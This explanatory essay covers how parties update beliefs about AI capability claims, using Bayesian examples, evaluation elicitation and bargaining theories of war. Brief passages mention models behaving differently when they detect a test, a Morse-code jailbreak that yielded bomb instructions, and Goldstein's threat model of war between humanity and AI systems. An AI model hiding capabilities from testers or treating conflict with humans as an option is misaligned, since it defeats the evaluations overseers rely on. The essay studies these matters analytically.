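# How parties update beliefs about AI capabilities when claims are hard to verify

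## Claims, evidence and why AI capabilities are hard to check

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, what it took to build, or how far one party is ahead of another. Companies make such claims when they launch a model or raise money, governments make them about their own industries and their rivals', and outside evaluators make them in test reports. Other people respond by investing, writing rules, restricting chip sales or speeding up their own projects, though most of them cannot check the claims. The company that trained a model knows how the model did in internal tests and how many chips the training used, while an outsider knows only what the company chose to publish. Economists use the term "private information" for what one party knows about its own strength and the other cannot observe.

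Bayes' rule specifies how far a belief should move when new evidence arrives. It is hard to apply to claims about AI because it requires an estimate of how likely the same evidence would have been if the claim were false. For most AI announcements, few people outside the company can estimate this well.

### What each party wants others to believe

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek gain by exaggerating their models' capabilities to investors and customers, who pay for strong models. They also have a reason to understate those capabilities to regulators, who may delay a strong model or attach conditions to it. Companies can also benefit from disclosing little. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports accounts in which companies that sell AI to American public agencies worried about what public disclosure would reveal to competitors. Some could not have disclosed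 everything anyway, because they had built on other firms' models and did not know what data had gone into them.

A defence ministry that wants a larger budget has reason to describe a rival as strong, while the same government may want to look stronger than it is to deter that rival. Governments also decide which of their findings to publish. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Trump administration officials told the government's testing unit to stop publishing its assessments of models, though the testing continued.

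That unit is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests models before and after release. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that by November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a budget of $10 million a year. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests leading systems before and after launch, and has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, evaluates AI models, including some that are not yet public. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes the index as an aggregate measure of model capability, with OpenAI's GPT-5 fixed at 150 points.

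Evaluators also have interests, since they need developers to give them access and readers to believe that this access has not softened their judgment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports METR's disclosure that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. METR takes no other payment from AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the company or by assessors it picked. This is slightly overstated, since two governments run their own tests, but the US tester, CAISI, also works with developers through voluntary agreements.

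None of these incentives shows that a particular statement is false. They bear on how surprising it is that someone made it.

### Four kinds of claim

How much an outsider can check depends on what the claim is about.

Claims about what a released model does are the easiest to check, because anyone with an account can test it. If the developer has published the model's trained parameters, or weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can test it without the developer's permission or knowledge. People still argue about such models, but mostly about how to test them.

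Only the developer and those it invites can examine an unreleased model. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Everyone else depends on what CAISI reports, and on CAISI being free to report it. The halt of June 2026 seems to have been only partial. The office's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. But GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so outsiders needed CAISI's help less than they would with an unreleased model.

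Claims about the chips, money or data used to build a model concern past events that the finished model does not record. A developer could support these claims by opening its records, but some records reveal more than others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes declaring which data centres a party owns, which is of less direct use to competitors, from declaring how a given model or output was produced. Negative claims are harder still to support, because a party that says it has *not* trained another large model must account for what its declared chips were doing and also convince others that it has no undeclared ones.

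The last kind of claim is about how fast a party is advancing. Estimating a rate takes at least two measurements, and outsiders usually base theirs on public releases. Suppose a developer's newest public model is two months behind its best internal one in January, and six months behind by the following January. Someone who tracks the releases will see eight months of progress when the developer made twelve, and may conclude that the developer is slowing down.

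### How far a belief should move

The rule for updating is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 60% is odds of 1.5 and 10% is odds of 1/9. The prior is the probability someone gives to the claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Then

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

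The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is the only place where the evidence enters.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks. Before the announcement, one observer thought this 10% likely and another thought it 60% likely. If a developer with such a model would announce it 90% of the time, and a developer without one would still make the same announcement 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The first observer's odds rise from 1/9 to 1/6, a probability of about 14%. The second observer's odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25, a probability of about 69%. The gap between them grows from 50 to about 55 percentage points, even though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

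Suppose instead that the model passes a test that a capable model passes 80% of the time and an incapable one 5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 16. The pass raises the doubter's probability that the model is capable to 64% and the believer's to 96%. If each of them acts on any probability above 50%, the test changes what the doubter does, whereas the announcement had no effect on what either of them did.

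Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when it is about as easy for a party to make if it is false as if it is true. The announcement above is close to cheap talk, which is why its ratio is close to 1. A costly signal is an act that a party without the claimed capability or intention would find too difficult or damaging to copy. Publishing a model's weights alongside a claim about it is close to a costly signal, because outsiders would expose a false claim within days. Spending a lot of money is not enough. A developer that spends billions on a data centre shows that it has billions to spend, but a developer whose research is going badly can build one too. Displays can also look more expensive than they are. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same aircraft past a parade more than once to make its fleet seem larger.

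The example assumed that both observers accept the ratio of 16. That is often the very thing in dispute. Say the doubter suspects that the developer trained its model on the test questions, and puts the chance of a false pass at 40% instead of 5%. For the doubter the ratio is then only 2, and the pass lifts 10% to 18%, while it still lifts the believer to 96%. A good test has pushed them from 50 points apart to 78. Between governments the suspicion may attach to the tester. CAISI's published tasks include evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards, so an official in Beijing could think that it would report a Chinese lag whether or not there was one. (When two rivals each stay too confident of their own chances, the result is mutual optimism, a subject of its own in the theory of bargaining.)

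A verification mechanism is any arrangement that lets one party check another's claim without relying on the other's word. It should lower the doubter's estimate of the false-pass rate, which is the chance that a false claim would pass the check, because reassuring someone who already believes the claim achieves very little.

### Why a failed test is weaker than a passed one

If a model breaks into a network in a fair test, it has that capability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find the way to bring it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, and tests with weak elicitation understate its capability. Testers elicit capability by finding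 the right instructions, allowing enough attempts and supplying tools. The software around the model, called its harness, can also change its score.

Suppose the prior probability that the capability exists is 30% and the false-pass rate is 5%. If the capability exists, strong elicitation detects it 80% of the time and weak elicitation 40% of the time.

| Elicitation | Ratio if the model passes | Belief after a pass | Ratio if the model fails | Belief after a failure |
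|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (detects 80%) | 16 | 87% | 0.21 | 8% |
| Weak (detects 40%) | 8 | 77% | 0.63 | 21% |

When testers are careless, a pass is still convincing, but a failure is much weaker evidence and leaves about a one-in-five chance that the capability is there. It would take four independent failures by careless testers to lower belief as far as one failure by careful testers does. Four runs by the same team with the same method would not be enough, because they are not independent.

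So a reader of a negative result needs to know how hard the testers tried. Testers often have little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. A voluntary standard that evaluators have adopted says at least 20 business days are often necessary. Disclosing test methods in full is also not always wise. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that techniques for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. It also judges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when someone asked in Morse code, a behavior researchers discovered only after release.

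Published research rarely makes these claims easier to check. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that test language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models (models that can work through a problem at length before answering) disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The models in the median paper trailed the best one publicly available at the time by 10.45 points on Epoch's index, more than the 7.9 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45-point figure relies on estimated test dates, and the median lag was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated their test date and tested a model with an index score. The audit did not re-run any tests, so it cannot show how many of the negative findings would have come out differently.

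A clean result can still be strong evidence, depending on the rate of harmful output being tested for. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a 520-prompt safety test meant to distinguish a model that produces harmful output at a certain rate from one that does so half as often. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a run with no harmful answers divides the odds of that rate by nearly 14. If it is 1 in 1,000, the same result multiplies the odds by only 0.77, while a run with one harmful answer multiplies them by 1.54. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 1.3 in 1,000. One harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean run below that threshold, and weaker evidence above it. Kaur does not claim to know on which side of the threshold the gravest capabilities fall, since nobody has good measurements of their rates.

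Running more prompts is an inefficient way to detect rare behaviour. In Kaur's illustrative figures, a skilled procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt with it provides as much evidence as a fixed list of about 4,400 prompts when the behaviour occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the procedure succeeded against 90% of both, a failed attempt would provide no evidence, so readers can't interpret a tester's failures from its success rate alone.

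### Why AI is harder to observe than missiles

Trained models are harder to count than missiles. A state must build each missile, and satellites can photograph the silos, but a trained model is a file that whoever holds it can easily copy and keep anywhere. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argues in an appendix on arms control that code, data and models are a poor gauge of what an organisation can do because they spread so easily. Inspectors can count and track chips, each of which performs a known number of operations per second, but this gives only an upper limit on what the organisation can do. A better training method doesn't change the building that houses the chips, so two data centres that look alike from above may be producing models of very different strength.

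A developer may keep its strongest model for its own staff, so outsiders never get to use it. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that doesn't arise with missiles.

Brundage and colleagues wrote their report before most of this was pressing. It grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. They objected that AI companies had published ethical principles that outsiders could not hold them to, and they wanted companies to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to be falsifiable, which evidence and argument can support or undermine. They thought many claims about AI were too vague to assess. Their ten recommendations included a task force on outside auditing, a detailed public account by at least one laboratory of the computing power used in a single project, and government funding for academics' computing so that universities could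 test industry's claims. They were concerned more with claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy than with claims about who was ahead, and they conceded that some important claims cannot be verified.

Later proposals addressed hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes mechanisms built into chips that would let a developer attest to how it had trained and tested a model, including how much reinforcement learning (training by reward) it had used. The developer could show this record to particular states without making it public. If a data centre kept such records of nearly everything it ran, its owner could also support a claim that no significant unverified training had taken place there. The records would not cover undeclared data centres.

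## Bargaining models: how disagreement about relative power lasts

Two governments can disagree about which of them is stronger and still make a deal. Political scientists use a simple model to work out how much the two sides can disagree before a deal becomes impossible. In the model, they either divide a prize or fight over it, with losses to both. Political scientists use it mainly to explain wars, and scholars of law and economics use a similar model to explain why some lawsuits go to trial.

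### The bargaining range

Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. They can agree on a split that gives A a share $x$ and B the rest, or they can fight, and the winner takes everything. A believes that A would win with probability $p_A$, and B believes that A would win with probability $p_B$. Fighting costs A $c_A$ and B $c_B$, as shares of the prize.

By its own estimate A can expect $p_A - c_A$ from fighting, so it will refuse any smaller share. B can expect $1 - p_B - c_B$ and will refuse any split that leaves it with less, which means that it will let A have at most $p_B + c_B$. A split that both accept exists only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum:

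$$p_A - c_A \le p_B + c_B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_A - p_B \le c_A + c_B$$

The bargaining range is the set of shares between A's minimum and B's maximum. No range exists when the two sides disagree by more than their combined cost of fighting.

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. A thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning a fight over it, B thinks A's chance is 0.4, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whatever the outcome. A will accept no less than 0.6 and B will give up no more than 0.5, so there is no deal. Now suppose new evidence cuts the disagreement from 0.3 to 0.15, with A's estimate of its chance at 0.6 and B's at 0.45. Both will then accept any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.55.

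The two sides are still mutually optimistic, which means that their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1. The sum was 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 before the new evidence and 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15 after it. Mutual optimism prevents a deal only when the excess over 1 is larger than the combined cost of fighting.

The model measures the damage from fighting as a share of the prize, so raising the stakes has the same effect as reducing the damage. If the prize doubles in value and the damage stays the same, the damage to each side falls to 0.05 of the prize, and the disagreement of 0.15 now rules out a deal. When parties come to think more is at stake, they need to agree more closely about who is ahead in order to reach a deal.

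The standard illustration comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. Two people bargain over $100, and each would have to pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If both know that the odds are even, fighting is worth $30 to each, and any split between $30 and $70 is better for both. If each is certain of winning, each will hold out for at least $80, and no split can satisfy both. Fearon proves that some split is always better for both sides than fighting if they share an estimate of the odds, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and the prize can be divided. He doubts that many real disputes are indivisible, since states can usually add payments or bring in other issues.

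### Why the sides do not share what they know

The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon quotes, argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." He thought fighting resolved the disagreement by forcing each side's expectations into line with its real strength, and that the war ended when the two agreed. He blamed the original disagreement mostly on irrational moods, nationalism and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men.

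Fearon asked how the disagreement could last between rational leaders. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he assumed that two rational people with the same information reach the same estimate. On this view, military analysts who draw different conclusions from the same facts are reasoning imperfectly, though understandably, given how complicated war is. Rational leaders can disagree only if they have private information, for example about their own weapons, plans or allies. But each leader then has reason to distrust their own estimate, because they know the other side has information they lack. If they pooled what they knew, they would reach a common estimate, which always leaves room for a deal.

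Fearon argues that the two sides don't resolve their disagreement by sharing what they know because each gains by misrepresenting it. A side that seems stronger or more willing to fight gets a better deal. He uses a model to show why talk then fails. In it, A demands a share of what is at stake, and B must accept or fight. Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.5, and fighting would cost A 0.1 and B either 0.1 or 0.3. B knows its own cost, but A knows only that the higher one is 60% likely. B will accept a demand for 0.6 in either case, but will accept a demand for 0.8 only if its cost is 0.3. Demanding 0.8 therefore gives A a 60% chance of getting 0.8 and a 40% chance of a war worth 0.4 to it, which averages 0.64. Since this is more than 0.6, A demands 0.8 and accepts a 40% risk of war.

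The risk of war stays at 40% even if B can speak first. If A lowered its demand whenever B claimed that its cost was only 0.1, B would make that claim whatever its cost was. The claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and A ignores it.

The example also counts against Blainey, because its two sides agree completely about relative strength and may still fight. It also illustrates a reply to Fearon. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, even an outsider who knows everything A knows can only forecast a 40% chance of war.

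B can make itself more convincing with a costly signal, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or making a public commitment that its own voters would punish it for breaking. Acts that create a real risk of war can be convincing because a less determined B would be more afraid of them, so a rational state may take that risk on purpose. Words alone did little in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders hardly changed their minds, as their secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

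States also hide strength. On the eve of their war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Those probabilities add up to nearly 1.5, so they could not both be right. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how a decade of reform had changed its own untested army. Its government would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its troops, and a state that reveals how it plans to win usually makes winning harder. Among the European powers, the main exception was Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally and knew more about its forces.

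Fearon acknowledged in 1995 that nobody had worked out the theory of this kind of concealment. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori (2008) later studied states that create uncertainty by arming in secret. If states do this deliberately, resolving the current uncertainty will not settle matters for long, because they have a reason to create more.

### What fighting teaches

Each side can learn things from a battle that it can't learn from the other's statements, because neither side can fake the result. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, models a war as a series of battles with bargaining in between. The sides take turns making offers, and whoever rejects an offer must fight a battle before making a counteroffer. Only B knows how likely it is to win each battle.

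Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be weak, in which case A wins 70% of battles, or strong, in which case A wins 40%. A loses 30% of battles against a weak B and 60% against a strong one, so each defeat doubles the odds that B is strong. A's probability that B is strong rises from 50% to 67% after one defeat and to 89% after three. After one win and one defeat it is about 53%, so A may learn very little from a war with mixed results.

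B's refusals are informative because each one leads to a battle. A weak B expects to do badly in that battle, so it has more reason than a strong B to accept the offer. If a weak B would refuse a given offer 30% of the time and a strong B would always refuse it, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 in favor of B being strong, which makes it stronger evidence than a lost battle.

Slantchev concludes that wars can end once the two sides' estimates are close enough, without either side believing it will lose. A state also doesn't need to expect victory to start a war, because a weak state can gain by fighting briefly and then settling if a stronger opponent slightly overrates it.

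He also concluded that A learned more from offers and refusals than from battles, but his proof that the proposed equilibrium existed contained a mistake. Slantchev (2006) published a correction under the same title. The problem arises if B does not mind delay, because a moderately strong B can then copy a very strong one by making offers that it knows A will reject. A learns nothing from such an offer and updates its estimate only from the battle that follows. A refusal is therefore good evidence only if waiting hurts the side that refuses.

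Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) also treats war as a costly process rather than a single gamble. Fighting carries a risk of military collapse, and the uncertainty may be about either the cost of fighting or the distribution of power. In a 2001 version that Slantchev describes, the side that lacks information makes every offer and improves it after each refusal. Weaker opponents settle early, so an opponent that holds out longer is more likely to be strong.

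Some rough evidence supports the idea that wars end when estimates converge. Most wars between states end in a negotiated settlement, as Fearon notes in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, and so do perhaps a third of civil wars. The many long wars are harder to explain this way, because fully rational sides would learn so much from each other's offers that they should settle quickly.

Disagreement may last partly because battles do not reveal everything the sides need to know. *Slow to Learn* (Spaniel 2018) considers uncertainty about how badly one side wants to conquer the other. Fighting does not bring beliefs fully together in this case, though it would if the uncertainty were about strength or resolve. After the September 11 attacks, American officials tried to negotiate a settlement that would have kept the Taliban in power in Afghanistan, but the talks failed.

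### Can rational sides both be optimistic?

Some theorists doubt that mutual optimism can cause a war between rational leaders. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay defended this view in 2007, and Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011. The problem goes back to a theorem by Robert Aumann, which Fearon cites. Under the theorem, rational people who started with the same prior cannot keep different estimates of an event once it is common knowledge between them that their estimates differ.

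Suppose two sides, A and B, have each tested a new weapon in secret, and each test had an even chance of success. If both tests succeeded or both failed, the sides are evenly matched. If only one succeeded, the side with the working weapon would win 90% of the time. In fact both succeeded. A knows only its own result, so it puts its chance of winning at 70%, halfway between 50% and 90%, and B does the same. Their estimates add up to 1.4, so even if fighting would lose each side 0.1 of the prize's value, no split satisfies both. But if A sees B preparing to fight, and knows that B would do so only with a working weapon, A should infer that B's test succeeded and cut its own estimate to 50%. B should reason likewise about A. Each side now expects only 0.4 from fighting, so both would rather split the prize evenly.

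This works only if each side sees that the other is ready to fight and can still call the fight off. Often one side has to commit first. Suppose B's spies have learned that A's test succeeded, while A has no spies. A can demand 0.6, which B would accept even with a working weapon, or almost everything, which B would accept only if its test had failed. The larger demand is worth about 0.7 to A on average, so A makes it. B's weapon works, so B refuses. Until it does, A gives itself a 70% chance of winning and B gives itself 50%. A learns from the refusal that B's weapon works, but too late to prevent the war.

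So the sceptics' argument is convincing for wars that both sides could stop at the last minute, but much less convincing when one side makes a demand and the other can only accept or reject it.

Mutual optimism is also possible when everyone agrees which side is stronger. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, a draft paper by Debs (2024), starts from Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities on a widely used index, and most analysts expected it to win quickly. In Debs's model, a strong country and a weak one bargain over two periods, each unsure of the other's fighting capabilities and resolve. The strong country makes a harsh offer, hoping that its opponent will collapse in the first round of fighting and that it will never need to make concessions. The weak country refuses, hoping to survive that round and get a better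 offer once the strong country tires of the war. The strong country is betting that its opponent lacks capabilities and the weak country that its opponent lacks resolve, so both can see a way to win while agreeing on who has the bigger army.

The result requires that capabilities matter more than resolve to how well the weak side does in a war, and that resolve matter more for the strong side. These conditions may not hold in a given war. Debs applies the model to the Pacific War of 1941–1945, which shows how the logic could fit one case but does not test it against wars in general.

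### When the sides start from different priors

These arguments all assume a common prior, meaning that the sides would agree if they had the same information. Two analysts who assign the same claim probabilities of 10% and 60% before seeing any evidence do not share a prior, and could still disagree after sharing all their information.

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam (2004) modelled war between sides with different priors. As Slantchev describes an earlier version of their model, each failure to agree leads to a costly fight, both sides update on the results, and their disagreement about who will win gradually disappears. Slantchev objects that the model's players are not rational, which makes its results hard to compare with those of other models. The economist Muhamet Yildiz, who also works without a common prior, thinks that rationality constrains how people act on their beliefs and revise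 them, and that two rational people may start with different beliefs.

*Bargaining without a Common Prior* (Yildiz 2003) shows that agreement does not always take longer when such optimism lasts longer. In its model, two players divide a dollar that loses value with time. On each date one player, chosen at random, proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. Proposing is an advantage, so a player who expects to make most of the future offers is optimistic about its bargaining power.

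In a two-date example, two players bargain over a dollar that is worth 1 today, 0.7 tomorrow and nothing after that, and each is certain that they will propose tomorrow. Whoever proposes tomorrow can take everything, because a refusal would leave both with nothing. Each player therefore wants at least 0.7 to settle today. Those demands total 1.4, more than the one dollar available, so they wait.

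Now the players have four dates, the dollar loses 30% of its remaining value after each one, and each player stays certain of making every remaining offer. The table works backwards from the last date and shows each share as a fraction of the dollar's value on that date.

| Date | What each player expects if there is no deal now | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing | The proposer takes the whole dollar |
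| 2 | All of it at date 3, worth 0.70 now | No deal, since 0.70 + 0.70 is more than 1 |
| 1 | All of it at date 3, worth 0.49 now | A deal: the proposer gives 0.49 and keeps 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.51 at date 1, worth 0.36 now | A deal, since 0.36 + 0.36 is less than 1 |

At date 0 each player is still just as sure of making the next offer, but the chance to make it is no longer worth much, because the other player will be just as stubborn at date 1 and will insist on 0.49. Each player therefore prefers settling at once to waiting. Yildiz proves that the players agree immediately whenever both know that their optimism will last long enough.

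The theorem concerns optimism about the shares in a future agreement, which is an important limit when applying it to war. Yildiz extends it to one example in which players are optimistic about their alternatives to a deal, but he warns that people who expect to take such an alternative may wait for it. A government that expects to fight and win is in that position, and the arithmetic of 0.7 and 0.4 still applies to it. The theorem also assumes two players who know each other's beliefs and will not revise their own much. Ali (2006) describes it as a result about bilateral bargaining, and with more than two parties even lasting optimism can cause some delay.

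*Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) models bargaining between players who do expect to revise their beliefs. Players who are confident of being right also expect events to prove it, so each side has reason to wait until the other has seen the proof and will accept worse terms.

A simplified two-date example separates the hope of persuading the other side from ordinary optimism. Two sides can settle today, or they can wait for a public event, such as a battle or a weapons test, and settle tomorrow for a prize that has lost 10% of its value. Each is 90% sure that the event will go its way. Suppose first that both are open to persuasion, so that whoever the event favours will get 0.8 of the prize. Each side expects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 tomorrow, which is worth about 0.67 today. Together they want 1.33, which is more than the whole prize, so they wait. Now suppose that both are set in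 their views, so that the event would move the split only from 0.5 to 0.55. Each then expects 0.54 tomorrow, worth 0.49 today. Together they want 0.97, so they can settle at once. Each side is 90% sure of the event in both cases, so the delay in the first comes from the hope of changing the other's mind.

In Yildiz's full model the players learn from how often each of them gets to make an offer. They learn quickly at first and more slowly as evidence accumulates. Write $n$ for the firmness of their initial beliefs, which works like the number of past observations behind them, and $\Delta/n$ for the initial excess of their estimates over 1. After $t$ rounds the excess is

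$$y_t = \frac{\Delta}{t+n}$$

If the prize keeps a fraction $\delta$ of its value from one round to the next, the players agree once the excess of their combined estimates over 1 is falling by no more than $(1-\delta)/\delta$ per round, and sometimes a little earlier. Suppose each player starts out 80% sure of making any given offer, with beliefs as firm as ten past observations would make them, and the prize loses 1% of its value per round. By Yildiz's formulas, they settle between rounds 10 and 13. Their estimates still add up to between 1.26 and 1.3 at that point, and their optimism does not become negligible until round 584. With the same initial optimism but beliefs ten times as firm, they settle immediately.

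Better evidence makes a deal easier once it has arrived, because it narrows the disagreement about relative power. But if both sides expect the evidence soon, and each expects it to favor its own side, they have a reason to delay the deal.

It is uncertain how much of the delay in real negotiations comes from optimism. Yildiz cites a 1989 study in which Henry Farber and Max Bazerman concluded that optimism could not explain how often parties to labour disputes settled before arbitration. But other researchers have found optimism to be common in surveys and laboratory negotiations.

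### Carrying the models over to AI

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* extends Fearon's framework from wars between states to conflict between humanity and AI systems. He argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to misjudge each other's strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and people and AI systems may analyse the same information differently. Fearon would count only private information as a rational source of disagreement. Differences in analysis are closer to what Smith and Stam or Yildiz describe, and sharing data would do less to remove them.

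Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, which would also be useful between governments. His larger argument assumes that AI systems have goals that conflict with human ones, can plan strategically, have roughly human-level power and can coordinate well enough to fight as a side. No such conflict has occurred, so nobody can use one to estimate the probabilities or costs in the model, and his claim that war would be relatively likely is a prediction from theory.

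In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suppose that the United States might develop AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival, and that those rivals might attack first to prevent it. They ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not use AI in that way. This is a problem of commitment as well as information, because a country that is about to become much stronger may be unable to commit itself now to restraint later. Powell (2006), whom they cite, showed that a large shift in power can lead to war even when neither side has private information.

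Costly signals work badly in this setting. A sum that looks like a serious sacrifice today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. An aggressive government could therefore pay it, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word. Intentions may also change, either because new leaders take office or because gaining power changes the existing ones.

According to Patell and Guest, doubt about American capabilities makes it easier for the United States to reassure a rival. The rival may not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would abuse it. If the rival gives each of these a probability of 50%, conditional on the ones before, it sees a 12.5% chance of the outcome it fears. If it is certain of the first two and doubts only American intentions, the chance rises to 50%, and the United States must do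 far more to reassure it. Uncertainty about capabilities causes conflict in Fearon's model, but here it helps keep the peace. A trustworthy test showing a large American lead could therefore make a rival more likely to attack, unless something also reassured it about how the United States would use that lead.

The rival may also attribute capabilities to the wrong party. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The analysts treated a private company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. The US government might then be held responsible for capabilities it does not control.

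Patell and Guest present restraint as one option to weigh against others. They support it with formal models and Cold War precedents, and they treat the decisive advantage as speculative. They do not measure what Chinese or Russian officials now believe about American AI, or how much any of the proposed signals would change those beliefs.

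## Experiments on negotiators: how beliefs about strength resist evidence

Fearon argued that rational people can disagree only if they have private information. Economists can test this in a laboratory by giving both sides the same file. Many of the experiments are about lawsuits, because a plaintiff and a defendant who cannot agree go before a judge, and researchers can measure each side's error against the judge's award. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers, and none of the experiments tested what a government believes about a rival's AI.

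### One file, two predictions

In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer published an experiment based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Students of law and public policy played the motorcyclist and the driver. Each read 27 pages of testimony and other evidence, knowing that the opponent had the same pages. A Texas judge had also read them and set an award of $30,560, which the experimenters kept secret until the end. Before bargaining, each student privately predicted the award and named a fair settlement.

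The students then had six five-minute rounds to settle. Both sides submitted a bid at the end of each round. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint; if not, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees. If a pair never settled, the judge's award applied and each side paid $25,000 in fees. The real stakes were small. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor 2006), the defendant started with $10, every $10,000 in the case was worth $1, and a prediction within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus.

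In an experiment on settlement negotiations, some students learned which side they were on before reading the case file, while others learned only after reading it and making their predictions. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that the two sides' predictions and ideas of a fair settlement differed significantly when students knew their roles from the start. These pairs also took longer to settle and failed to reach a settlement more often.

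Psychologists call this self-serving bias. In a lawsuit, a biased party reads ambiguous facts in its own favour and so expects the court to side with it. In an influential 1984 model of litigation, George Priest and Benjamin Klein assumed instead that each side's errors were random and averaged out to zero. With random errors, the plaintiff expects a smaller award than the defendant does in about half of cases, and those cases can settle easily. Self-serving bias pushes both sides towards optimism in most cases, which makes settlement harder.

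In earlier experiments, the more biased pairs had settled less often, but this might have been because stubborn people both predict badly and bargain badly. Changing when people learned their roles also dealt with this objection, since stubborn people should turn up in both groups and only the timing differed. Autor notes that once the researchers allowed for differences in perception, the timing no longer seemed to matter, as one would expect if the timing affected settlement by changing how students read the file.

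The effect is probably smaller than the original experiment suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who learned their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian comparison of the old and new results shifted most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems to overstate the result. Their data do support the original explanation of how the bias works, since the students' slanted weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of the effect on settlement.

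Private information did surprisingly little to stop pairs from choosing the outcome that paid them the most in total in another well-known set of bargaining experiments. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer (1982), whose work McAdams (1998) reviews, gave two students a chart showing what each would be paid under each possible outcome. A coin toss decided which student could choose the outcome alone. The highest combined payment was $14, but a selfish chooser would pick an outcome with a lower total. The students could talk and agree to share the money, and 23 of 24 pairs chose the $14 outcome. When each student could see only their own payments, 19 of 20 pairs still did.

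These students could tell each other what they knew, and after that there was nothing left to interpret. Groups of three with two people in control and limited information did worse, and only 9 of 15 found the best outcome. In the Texas case, both sides had all the evidence, but many pairs still failed because they disagreed about what it meant. The two designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that exchanging data will not always bring two estimates together.

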